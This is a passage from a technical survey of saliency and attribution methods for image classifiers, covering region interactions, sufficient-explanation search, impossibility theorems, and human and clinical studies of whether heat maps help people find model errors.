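A heat map gives each region one number, and some facts about a classifier can't be expressed that way. Using more masks or a cleaner fill won't recover these facts, because even a map computed from the class scores for every combination of regions would leave them out.

### Interactions between regions

The three-region classifier reaches its full 0.8 when either eye is visible. Compare it with two others that give the whole image the same score of 0.9:

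| What the classifier needs | Class score | Drop when one eye goes | Drop when both eyes go | Interaction of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either eye | 0.8 · min(1, xA + xB) + 0.1 · xC | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Each eye adds a share | 0.4 · xA + 0.4 · xB + 0.1 · xC | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both eyes | 0.8 · xA · xB + 0.1 · xC | 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.8 |

All three classifiers have Shapley values of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.10, and integrated gradients and the equally weighted regression give the same values. Someone who has only this map can't tell whether covering one eye would lower the output by 0, 0.4 or 0.8. Occlusion distinguishes the three classifiers from each other, but it can't distinguish the first from a classifier that ignores the eyes altogether.

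The last column holds the missing information. It is a signed sum over the four ways of keeping or removing two regions, which *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) credits to Grabisch and Roubens:

I(A, B) = u(A and B) − u(A) − u(B) + u(neither)

A negative value means the regions provide overlapping evidence, and a positive value means they contribute more together than separately. The HSIC pair score for the puma's whiskers could not distinguish between these cases.

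*One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example of image regions working together. A VGG network labelled a photograph of a seashore "shopping cart", apparently because a fence looked like one. With only the fence visible, the probability of "shopping cart" was 52%. Adding the fence's reflection raised it to more than 83%, but the reflection alone wasn't enough to produce the label. A single number for the reflection can't show that its effect depends on the fence.

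When an image has more than two regions, the interaction between two of them can depend on which others are visible. The Shapley interaction index averages the signed sum over all sets of other regions, giving each set size equal weight. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy of Visual Concepts in DNNs* (2021) breaks the index down by the number of other pixels present. For example, suppose an image shows a background and an animal with three eyes, any of which is enough for the 0.8. Two of the eyes have an interaction of −0.8 when nothing else is visible, −0.4 on average with one other region visible, and 0 with both, so an analyst who tested the pair only in the otherwise complete image would find no interaction. The index is the average of these three values, −0.4.

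Pairwise terms aren't always enough either. The three eyes' contribution to this classifier's score is the sum of 0.8 for each visible eye, −0.8 for each visible pair and 0.8 when all three are visible. Without the last term, the sum for three visible eyes would be zero. CoPAIR, the coarse starting method from *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, relies on such higher-order terms being small for the few large groups of regions it tests first.

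A 224-by-224-pixel image has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, too many to measure in practice, so researchers sample pairs or use small images. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) found that interactions weakened as the distance between pixels grew, both in MNIST's handwritten digits and in CIFAR-100's very small photographs. *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification* (2022) describes earlier work in which strongly interacting pixels clustered around the parts of the face in photographs of faces. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (2024) points out that such measurements still depend on the replacement values.

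### Several regions that are each enough

If any of several sets of image regions is enough for a classification, listing those sets may be clearer than reporting how the regions interact. Shitole and colleagues searched for such sets in ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. They divided each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid and blacked out all but a few patches. They call a set of patches a minimal sufficient explanation if it keeps at least 90% of the original class probability and no smaller subset does.

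For the toy classifier, the minimal sufficient explanations are "A and C" and "B and C", because one eye alone gives slightly less than 90% of the full score.

The search works like a greedy search but keeps several unfinished sets instead of one. It starts from the patches ranked highest in an existing heat map, extends every set by one patch, keeps the best 3 or 15 results, and repeats. For about 80% of the photographs, it found a sufficient set of at most ten patches, a fifth of the image. Grad-CAM's highest-ranked patches were sufficient at that size for only about half of the photographs.

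Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 explanations per photograph when no two may share a patch, and 4.51 when two may share one. But they also report that 79% of photographs had exactly one explanation without shared patches and 18% had two to four, which implies an average nearer 1.2. Even on these lower figures, almost a fifth of the photographs had at least two separate regions that were each enough to support the classification. The counts also depend on how patches are hidden, since small sets of patches explained more photographs when the hidden patches were blurred instead of blacked out.

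*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) proves that an image with n parts can, in principle, have as many minimal sufficient explanations as there are ways to choose half of the parts. For 49 patches, that is about 63 trillion. A classifier that checks whether at least half of an image is green reaches this maximum on an all-green image. Its heat map would be even, but so would that of a classifier that needs every patch.

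Shitole and colleagues select three explanations that overlap as little as possible and draw them as a structured attention graph. Each explanation is a set of image patches at the top of the graph. Each step down removes one patch and shows the resulting class probability, and a branch stops when that probability falls below 40%. A reader can see that another region would have supported the classification equally well, and which patches matter within each region.

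In a test of the graphs, 60 engineering students looked at two partly covered copies of a photograph and predicted which one the network would score higher. Each student answered ten questions, so guessing would get 5 right on average. Students with graphs averaged 8.6, compared with 5.4 for those with heat maps from I-GOS, the predecessor of IGOS++, and 5.3 for those with Grad-CAM. Another 40 students used reduced versions of the graphs and scored significantly lower. One of these versions showed only the sufficient regions, without the copies below them, so a list of alternatives alone was less helpful than the full graph.

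The questions suited the graphs, which display the network's scores for partly covered copies of the same photograph. The study shows that people can use these scores to predict the effect of other coverings, but not that graphs would be better for other purposes. The students also took longer to read the graphs.

Networks differ in how much they rely on alternatives. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, ran a similar search on 5,000 photographs, with blurred patches and no limit on overlap. They also counted the smaller sets inside each explanation that kept at least half of the original probability:

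| Network | Explanations per image | Patches in each | Smaller sets that keep half the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2, with newer training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T, a transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S, a transformer | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S trained to imitate a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

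Researchers call traditional convolutional networks disjunctive because these networks accept any of several small combinations of image patches but lose confidence quickly when a combination is incomplete. ConvNeXt and ordinary transformers are more compositional, meaning their confidence falls gradually as patches disappear. In further experiments, the researchers traced the difference mainly to normalisation, the step that rescales a network's internal activity. Networks that rescale using statistics from a whole batch of images were less compositional than those that use each image's own statistics.

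The original ResNet50 has the fewest explanations in the table, so only the newer convolutional networks clearly have many alternatives. The last column separates the groups better, although a few photographs with very large explanations could dominate its averages. If the distinction holds, a heat map with one number per patch should describe a compositional network fairly well and a disjunctive one badly.

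In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) divide an image into sufficient and necessary parts without access to the network's internals. They also find a part that the network classifies with the same confidence as the original image. The whole process takes about 6 seconds per image for ResNet50.

### Responses that support, oppose or vanish

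Two regions can also get the same value for different reasons. One may raise the score consistently, while the other affects the score of half-hidden images but makes no difference once the whole image is visible. You designed DECAF to separate such cases. The name stands for decomposition of evidence, contradiction and fragility, and the method works as follows:

1. Choose a comparison image that differs from the original in one respect, such as the background or a missing part. Compute d, the original's score minus the comparison's.
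2. Start both images from the same uninformative state, reveal them in matching stages, and record the difference r(t) at each stage t.
3. If d is smaller in size than a threshold ε, count every response |r(t)| as fragility.
4. Otherwise, count a response with the same sign as d as evidence and one with the opposite sign as contradiction.

Averaged over the stages, the three parts add up exactly to the average size of the response. Suppose the toy image fades in evenly from nothing and ε is 0.02:

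| What the comparison image lacks | Final difference d | Average response | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eye | 0 | 0.2 | Fragility |
| Both eyes | 0.8 | 0.6 | Evidence |
| Background | 0.1 | 0.05 | Evidence |

The labels depend on the choice of comparison image, path and threshold. An eye's response counts as fragility when the comparison image keeps the other eye, and as evidence when it doesn't. Occlusion has the same problem with redundant evidence. If the regions appear one at a time and eye B comes before eye A, removing A never causes a response. If A comes first, removing it causes a response of 0.8 until B appears. With a threshold of 0.2, the background's response would then count as fragility.

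You states this dependence explicitly and says that the labels don't reveal the cause of a response. Fragility may come from unnatural intermediate images or from a network that is close to changing its decision.

In You's controlled tests, the labels corresponded to behaviour he measured separately. He trained 30 networks on computer-generated scenes in which changing the wall colour preserved, cancelled or reversed the effect of an object's colour. The amount of contradiction correlated at 0.961 with how often the networks' answers swapped, while the total response correlated at −0.036.

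He then audited 72 networks on ImageNet-9, which contains photographs in nine broad classes and versions that place the same object on different backgrounds. For each case, he recorded whether a new background disrupted the prediction, whether it drew the prediction towards the background's own class, and whether a case with almost no final difference was sensitive to other background changes, such as blur or noise. Using 32 of the networks, he matched cases that behaved differently but whose total responses differed by at most 5%. The largest of DECAF's three parts agreed with an observed behaviour in 96.4% of cases, compared with 35.0% for the size of the response alone.

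The comparison is biased towards DECAF. A single number can't show which of three labels applies, so the scoring rule splits its credit three ways, which gives about 35.0%. The behavioural test for fragility also uses DECAF's cut-off of 0.02, so some of the agreement is built in.

You's separate test of fragility has a similar problem. He reports how well each measure ranked sensitive cases above the others, where guessing scores 0.5. Fragility scored 0.878 and the total response 0.433. But he says the test included only cases below the cut-off, where the two measures are by definition the same number, so their scores should match. If the test included other cases too, the shared cut-off could explain much of the gap. For detecting reliance on the background, evidence scored 0.930, total response 0.900 and the plain final difference 0.960, though that behaviour is itself a change between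 the two final images.

The strongest result for DECAF may be its comparison of two reveal paths. Revealing the photographs patch by patch instead of fading them in increased the total response by nearly 80%. Evidence hardly changed, while fragility more than quadrupled. Rankings of the networks by total response correlated at only 0.17 or 0.26 between the two paths, depending on the type of background, compared with 0.86 or 0.77 for rankings by evidence. Comparing networks by total response alone would therefore largely measure the effect of the path.

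### What no Shapley map can guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods that are both complete and linear can lose all the information needed to answer some questions. Completeness is the adding-up property. Linearity means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the value it would get if its own function were the whole model. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties. An analyst might ask, for example, whether the score would rise, fall or stay the same if one feature moved slightly from its present value.

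An image with a single pixel shows the difficulty. Suppose the pixel's brightness is 0.6, the baseline is black, and three models all score 0 at black and 0.6 at the pixel's current brightness. The first model's score rises steadily with brightness. The second's climbs to 0.8 at a brightness of 0.4 and then falls. The third's reaches 0.6 early and stays there. Completeness requires the pixel's value to be 0.6 in all three cases, yet making the pixel slightly brighter would raise the first score, lower the second and leave the third unchanged. Linearity extends the argument to images with many pixels, because it lets such a function determine one pixel's value regardless of the others.

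In general, for any behaviour near the image and any value on the map, some model has both. It follows that any test that uses only the map to decide between two behaviours satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where these are the rates of correct "no" and correct "yes" answers that the test can guarantee for every model. A coin toss does equally well. The theorem requires a baseline some distance from the present value and a class of models rich enough to contain simple piecewise linear functions, which neural networks of moderate size satisfy. It also requires features that can take more than a few values. For regions that are only present or absent, the three classifiers with eyes make a similar point.

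This is a worst-case result. A particular trained network may be much simpler than the models in the proof, and for a linear model the maps are correct. But failures also occur in simple models. For curves of the form a·xⁿ − x, with a random, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the sign of a complete and linear attribution value disagrees with the true slope at least a quarter of the time.

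The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, which always gives the correct answer to such questions for small enough changes. It also doesn't cover LIME, occlusion, RISE or mask search, because they don't guarantee completeness, but that doesn't make them reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues list RISE and mask search among methods that do better than Shapley values on many tasks in practice, but say nobody has proved when these methods can be trusted.

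They trained ten networks on each of three collections of small images, then tested how well each method predicted whether brightening a pixel would raise the score and whether the score was sensitive to that pixel. Every method they tried (Shapley values, integrated gradients, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME) did about as well as guessing. The tests covered only single pixels, not whole regions.

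Their alternative is to state the question precisely and put it to the network directly. To find out whether a score depends on a pixel, the analyst draws n random values for it within the range of interest, runs the network on each and looks for a change. If the score can't change faster than a rate L, the range has width δ and the smallest change that matters is ε, this test never reports a dependence that isn't there, and it detects a real one with probability of at least

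1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs are enough for more than 90%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels that vary together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate about 20,000 runs, more than twice what RISE uses for ResNet50. L is usually unknown for a deep network, and a steeper network needs more runs.

Much of that computation goes toward guaranteeing a result for every possible change to the watermark. To find out only whether erasing the watermark changes the decision, an analyst can erase it from a few hundred photographs and count how many decisions change. This answers the question without a heat map, but only for those photographs and the fill used to replace the watermark. All such tests depend on the network treating altered images like any others. A developer can build a network that behaves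 differently on perturbed inputs, so these explanations are weak evidence when a model's owner is uncooperative.

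## Whether the maps help people find a model's errors

People use heat maps to check whether a network relies on a suspected cue, to look for unexpected cues, and to justify individual decisions. Automatic tests of faithfulness can't show whether a map helps with any of these, because they don't involve a person reading the map.

Many recent studies with human participants measure only whether people like the maps. In *AIM* (2025), participants compared Grad-CAM maps from a standard network and a modified one, and chose the modified network's map in 70.7% of evaluations. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether plain gradient maps gave them enough information to understand a decision and made them trust it. Neither study included a perturbation method.

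*MorphoSHAP* (2026) did include one, PartitionSHAP, which computes Shapley values for rectangular parts of the image. Participants in the study saw a masked image that revealed only the area a map had selected, and tried to name the class. This tests whether people can recognise the class from that area. If a network identified horses by a photographer's watermark, a faithful map would reveal the watermark and the participants would fail.

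### Predicting what the network will do

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested understanding more directly by having 1,150 online participants learn to predict a network's answers. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's answers and, in most groups, heat maps. They then predicted its answers for seven new images without maps. One group never saw maps, and another saw maps, made without the network, that marked eye-catching areas.

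There were three tasks, each with its own network. The first network had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background. The second distinguished two plant families by their leaves, which have similar shapes. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions over the three rounds, with an asterisk where the improvement over no map was statistically significant:

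| Map shown while learning | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Map made without the network | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Occlusion | 74.9* | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5* | 82.6 | 53.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0* | 85.0* | 55.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1 | 83.4* | 58.7 |
| Plain gradient | 65.6 | 84.8* | 60.0 |
| Gradient × input | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |

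Occlusion, the only perturbation method in the study, clearly helped people predict the outputs of the network that relied on the background. Ribeiro and colleagues had earlier found that LIME helped people detect the same kind of bias. But none of the maps helped people with the fox task, which was the closest to finding out why an ordinary network makes mistakes.

Maps with better deletion scores were not more useful, and if anything the relation was slightly negative. Colin and colleagues suggest that maps fail on the foxes because they show which parts of the image the network relied on but not which features it used there. A map that marks a fox's ears doesn't show whether the network responded to their shape, their colour or the texture of the fur. This hardly matters with huskies and wolves, because a reader who sees the snow marked can guess the rule, but the maps for the two kinds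 of fox mark similar places.

To test this idea, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The more similar the regions, the less the maps helped. This fits the idea, but the comparison covers only three tasks, and the tasks also differed in the network used and in how much participants already knew about the classes.

### Checking a suspected cue

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to rely on a cue planted in one class: a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to new images and counted how often the network's prediction switched to that class. They treated a network as relying on the cue if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as ignoring it if less than 10%.

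They then compared the networks' heat maps with an ideal map that marks only the cue. All four methods were gradient-based. These are the average similarities for dog photographs with a tag, on a scale where identical images score 1:

| Method | Network that relies on the tag | Network that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
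| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag almost equally for both networks, so a developer who suspected the tag would probably have blamed either network. The gap was wider for X-rays of hands, where the plain gradient scored 0.65 and 0.56. The maps did badly with the blurred background even when the network relied on it.

A perturbation map might raise fewer false alarms, because covering a tag that the network ignores removes nothing it uses, although the fill could still affect the score. D-RISE's maps highlighted the coloured dot that its developers had planted, but the developers showed only a few images. The most reliable check in the 2022 study needed no map. To sort the networks, the researchers added the cue and recorded the answers, which is itself a perturbation experiment.

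### Finding an unsuspected cue

Someone who doesn't know about a cue may never look at an image that contains it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore also compared the maps of flawed and sound networks on images without the cue. For hand X-rays, with the tag as the cue, the similarity between the maps was 0.75 with guided backpropagation and 0.35 to 0.39 with the other three methods. They concluded that the maps don't reliably reveal the flaw. By their rule of thumb, 0.35 to 0.39 is only weak similarity, so the maps did differ. But a developer usually has only one network and can't tell from its map what a sound network's map would look like.

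*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all kinds of explanation when the cue is unknown, and argues that some may be effective. But a person might not notice the problem even when two networks' explanations differ measurably.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for deployment, and only some were warned that it might rely on a spurious cue. SmoothGrad was the only heat map in the study. For the flawed network, the median rating among people who weren't warned was 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 with the predictions alone. The maps made people less willing to recommend the network, but not enough for them to reject it.

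A warning didn't change either median. The only group that rejected the flawed network, with a median of 2, had received both a warning and explanations from TCAV. This method measures how strongly a network responds to concepts chosen by the user, so someone has to think of the cue first.

The husky experiment had a better outcome, although its participants had to work out the role of the background for themselves. They saw several decisions, many of them wrong, on images where the cue was plainly visible. A map may therefore help people discover a cue when they are already looking at images that reveal it.

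Kang and colleagues offer a way to find such images. Using their token-removal method for vision transformers, they compare the largest drop in class probability outside the object's box with the largest drop inside it:

spuriosity = largest drop outside the box / largest drop inside the box

If removing a background token lowers the probability by at most 0.2 and removing a token on the object lowers it by at most 0.1, the ratio is 2. A developer can sort thousands of images by this ratio without suspecting a specific error beforehand. On ImageNet, the method identified classes in which several networks relied on watermarks or background details. However, it works only for transformers, needs boxes around the objects and can miss a cue inside the box.

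### Comparing maps with experts' outlines

In medicine, researchers often check whether a map marks the place where an expert sees the disease. Most of these maps are gradient-based. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* covers 127 studies, of which 31 used Grad-CAM, three used SHAP and one used LIME.

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) tested seven methods, including occlusion, in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and three others outlined them independently for comparison. The researchers measured how much the maps overlapped the first group's outlines and how often a map's brightest point fell inside them. All seven methods did worse than the second group of radiologists. Occlusion may have been at a particular disadvantage because its 40-pixel square moved in steps of 40 pixels, which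 allowed only 64 positions on a 320-pixel image.

Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the outlines was 26.6% lower than the radiologists' on average, and 76.2% lower for lung lesions. The network was excellent at detecting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, but the map's brightest point fell on the device in only 35.7% of cases.

Saporta and colleagues point out that a poor match between a map and a radiologist's outline can mean that the network relied on the wrong evidence and the map showed this correctly, that the network was right and the map wrong, or that both were wrong. The overlap score can't distinguish these cases. A network also doesn't need everything a radiologist outlines. One map's brightest point lay inside the outline of a pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung, although the map and the outline shared only 7.8% of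 their combined area.

A map can also match a radiologist's outline when the network relies on the wrong evidence. Suppose a network detects a collapsed lung by the drain that doctors insert to treat it. If the drain lies inside the outline, a map that marks the drain counts as correct, even though the network would miss patients who haven't been treated yet. As in the pointing game, a method that tends to mark the middle of the image could also match the outline even when the network relies on a label in the corner.

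### Justifying a single decision

A doctor who sees a heat map beside a diagnosis needs to know whether that diagnosis is likely to be right. *PulmoX-Net* reports that clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps for a chest X-ray classifier and found that 95% at least partly matched the expected area. But the network had classified all 100 images correctly, so the review couldn't show whether maps look different when the network is wrong.

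Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested exactly this. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital, then evaluated both there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. About half to two thirds of the findings the networks reported were wrong. To measure how anatomically plausible a map was, the researchers used

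E = share of the map's brightness on the chest / share of the image the chest covers

A map with 90% of its brightness on a chest that covers 60% of the image gets 1.5. If plausible maps accompany correct decisions, correct findings should have higher values of E than wrong ones. The table shows how often that was true for random pairs of one correct and one wrong finding by the convolutional network, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing:

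| Signal | Training hospital | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| E from Grad-CAM | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| E from LIME | 0.496 | 0.411 | 0.600 |

LIME, the perturbation method in the comparison, did no better than Grad-CAM, though its figures come from smaller samples of up to 500 X-rays per site. At Stanford, LIME maps tended to be more plausible for wrong findings than for correct ones. In Hanoi, both LIME and Grad-CAM maps were informative, but less so than the network's confidence. Adding E from Grad-CAM to an error detector based on confidence never meaningfully improved it, and made it worse in Hanoi.

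Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence, which lies in the chest as real evidence does. Their measure, E, is crude because it gives a map that highlights the wrong lung the same value as one that highlights the correct lung. No radiologist looked at the maps in this experiment, so a skilled reader might notice something E misses.

In *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022) showed 36 radiologists occlusion maps for 20 lung scans, five of which the network had misclassified, and asked them to describe the highlighted areas. The radiologists agreed on a basic label, such as "vessel" or "nodule", for only 5 of 41 areas. The standard for agreement seems to have been strict, because average agreement on benign scans was 72% when the network was right and 66%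 when it was wrong.

The network had mistaken three benign scans for cancer. Most radiologists also called the highlighted areas in these scans nodules, and they used words associated with cancer more often than for the other benign scans. The highlighted areas really did look suspicious, so the radiologists had little reason to overrule the network. With so few errors and no comparison group without maps, the study can't show whether the maps changed anyone's diagnosis, though it does show that experts can interpret the same highlighted area differently.

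### Whole slides in pathology

The practical difficulties are greater in pathology. A digital microscope slide can contain more than a billion pixels, or about 20,000 patches of 224 by 224 pixels. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* notes that a method like RISE needs thousands of forward passes per slide. If each pass covers the whole slide, making one map with 4,000 masks requires about 80 million patch evaluations.

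The masked slides are also unlike any of the network's training images, so a black square may itself lower the cancer score. A square the white of empty glass would be closer to those images, but the network might respond to it as it would to a tear or a natural gap in the tissue.

Many pathology systems first compute features for each patch and then combine them into one prediction for the slide. An analyst can leave out a patch's features and repeat only the last step, which is much faster and requires no fill. The resulting map can't show anything smaller than a patch. Redundant evidence is still a problem, because a tumour may extend over hundreds of patches and removing any one of them may change nothing. A hospital that buys a closed commercial product can't use this shortcut, but it can still submit altered slides, which is one reason perturbation methods remain attractive even though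 they are slow.

According to the same review, clinical trust requires both causal validity, which means that changing the region marked on the map changes the prediction, and causability, which means that the map helps a pathologist form a clinically meaningful understanding. For finding errors, however, the most useful map may be one that has only causal validity. If covering the edge of a slide changes a cancer diagnosis, and other fills give the same result, the pathologist has good reason to suspect the network because the map makes no medical sense.

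It is disputed whether a clinical tool needs such a map. The review describes a panel of 37 experts who considered accurate reference labels, performance and generalisability essential for AI-based biomarkers, but explainability only recommended.
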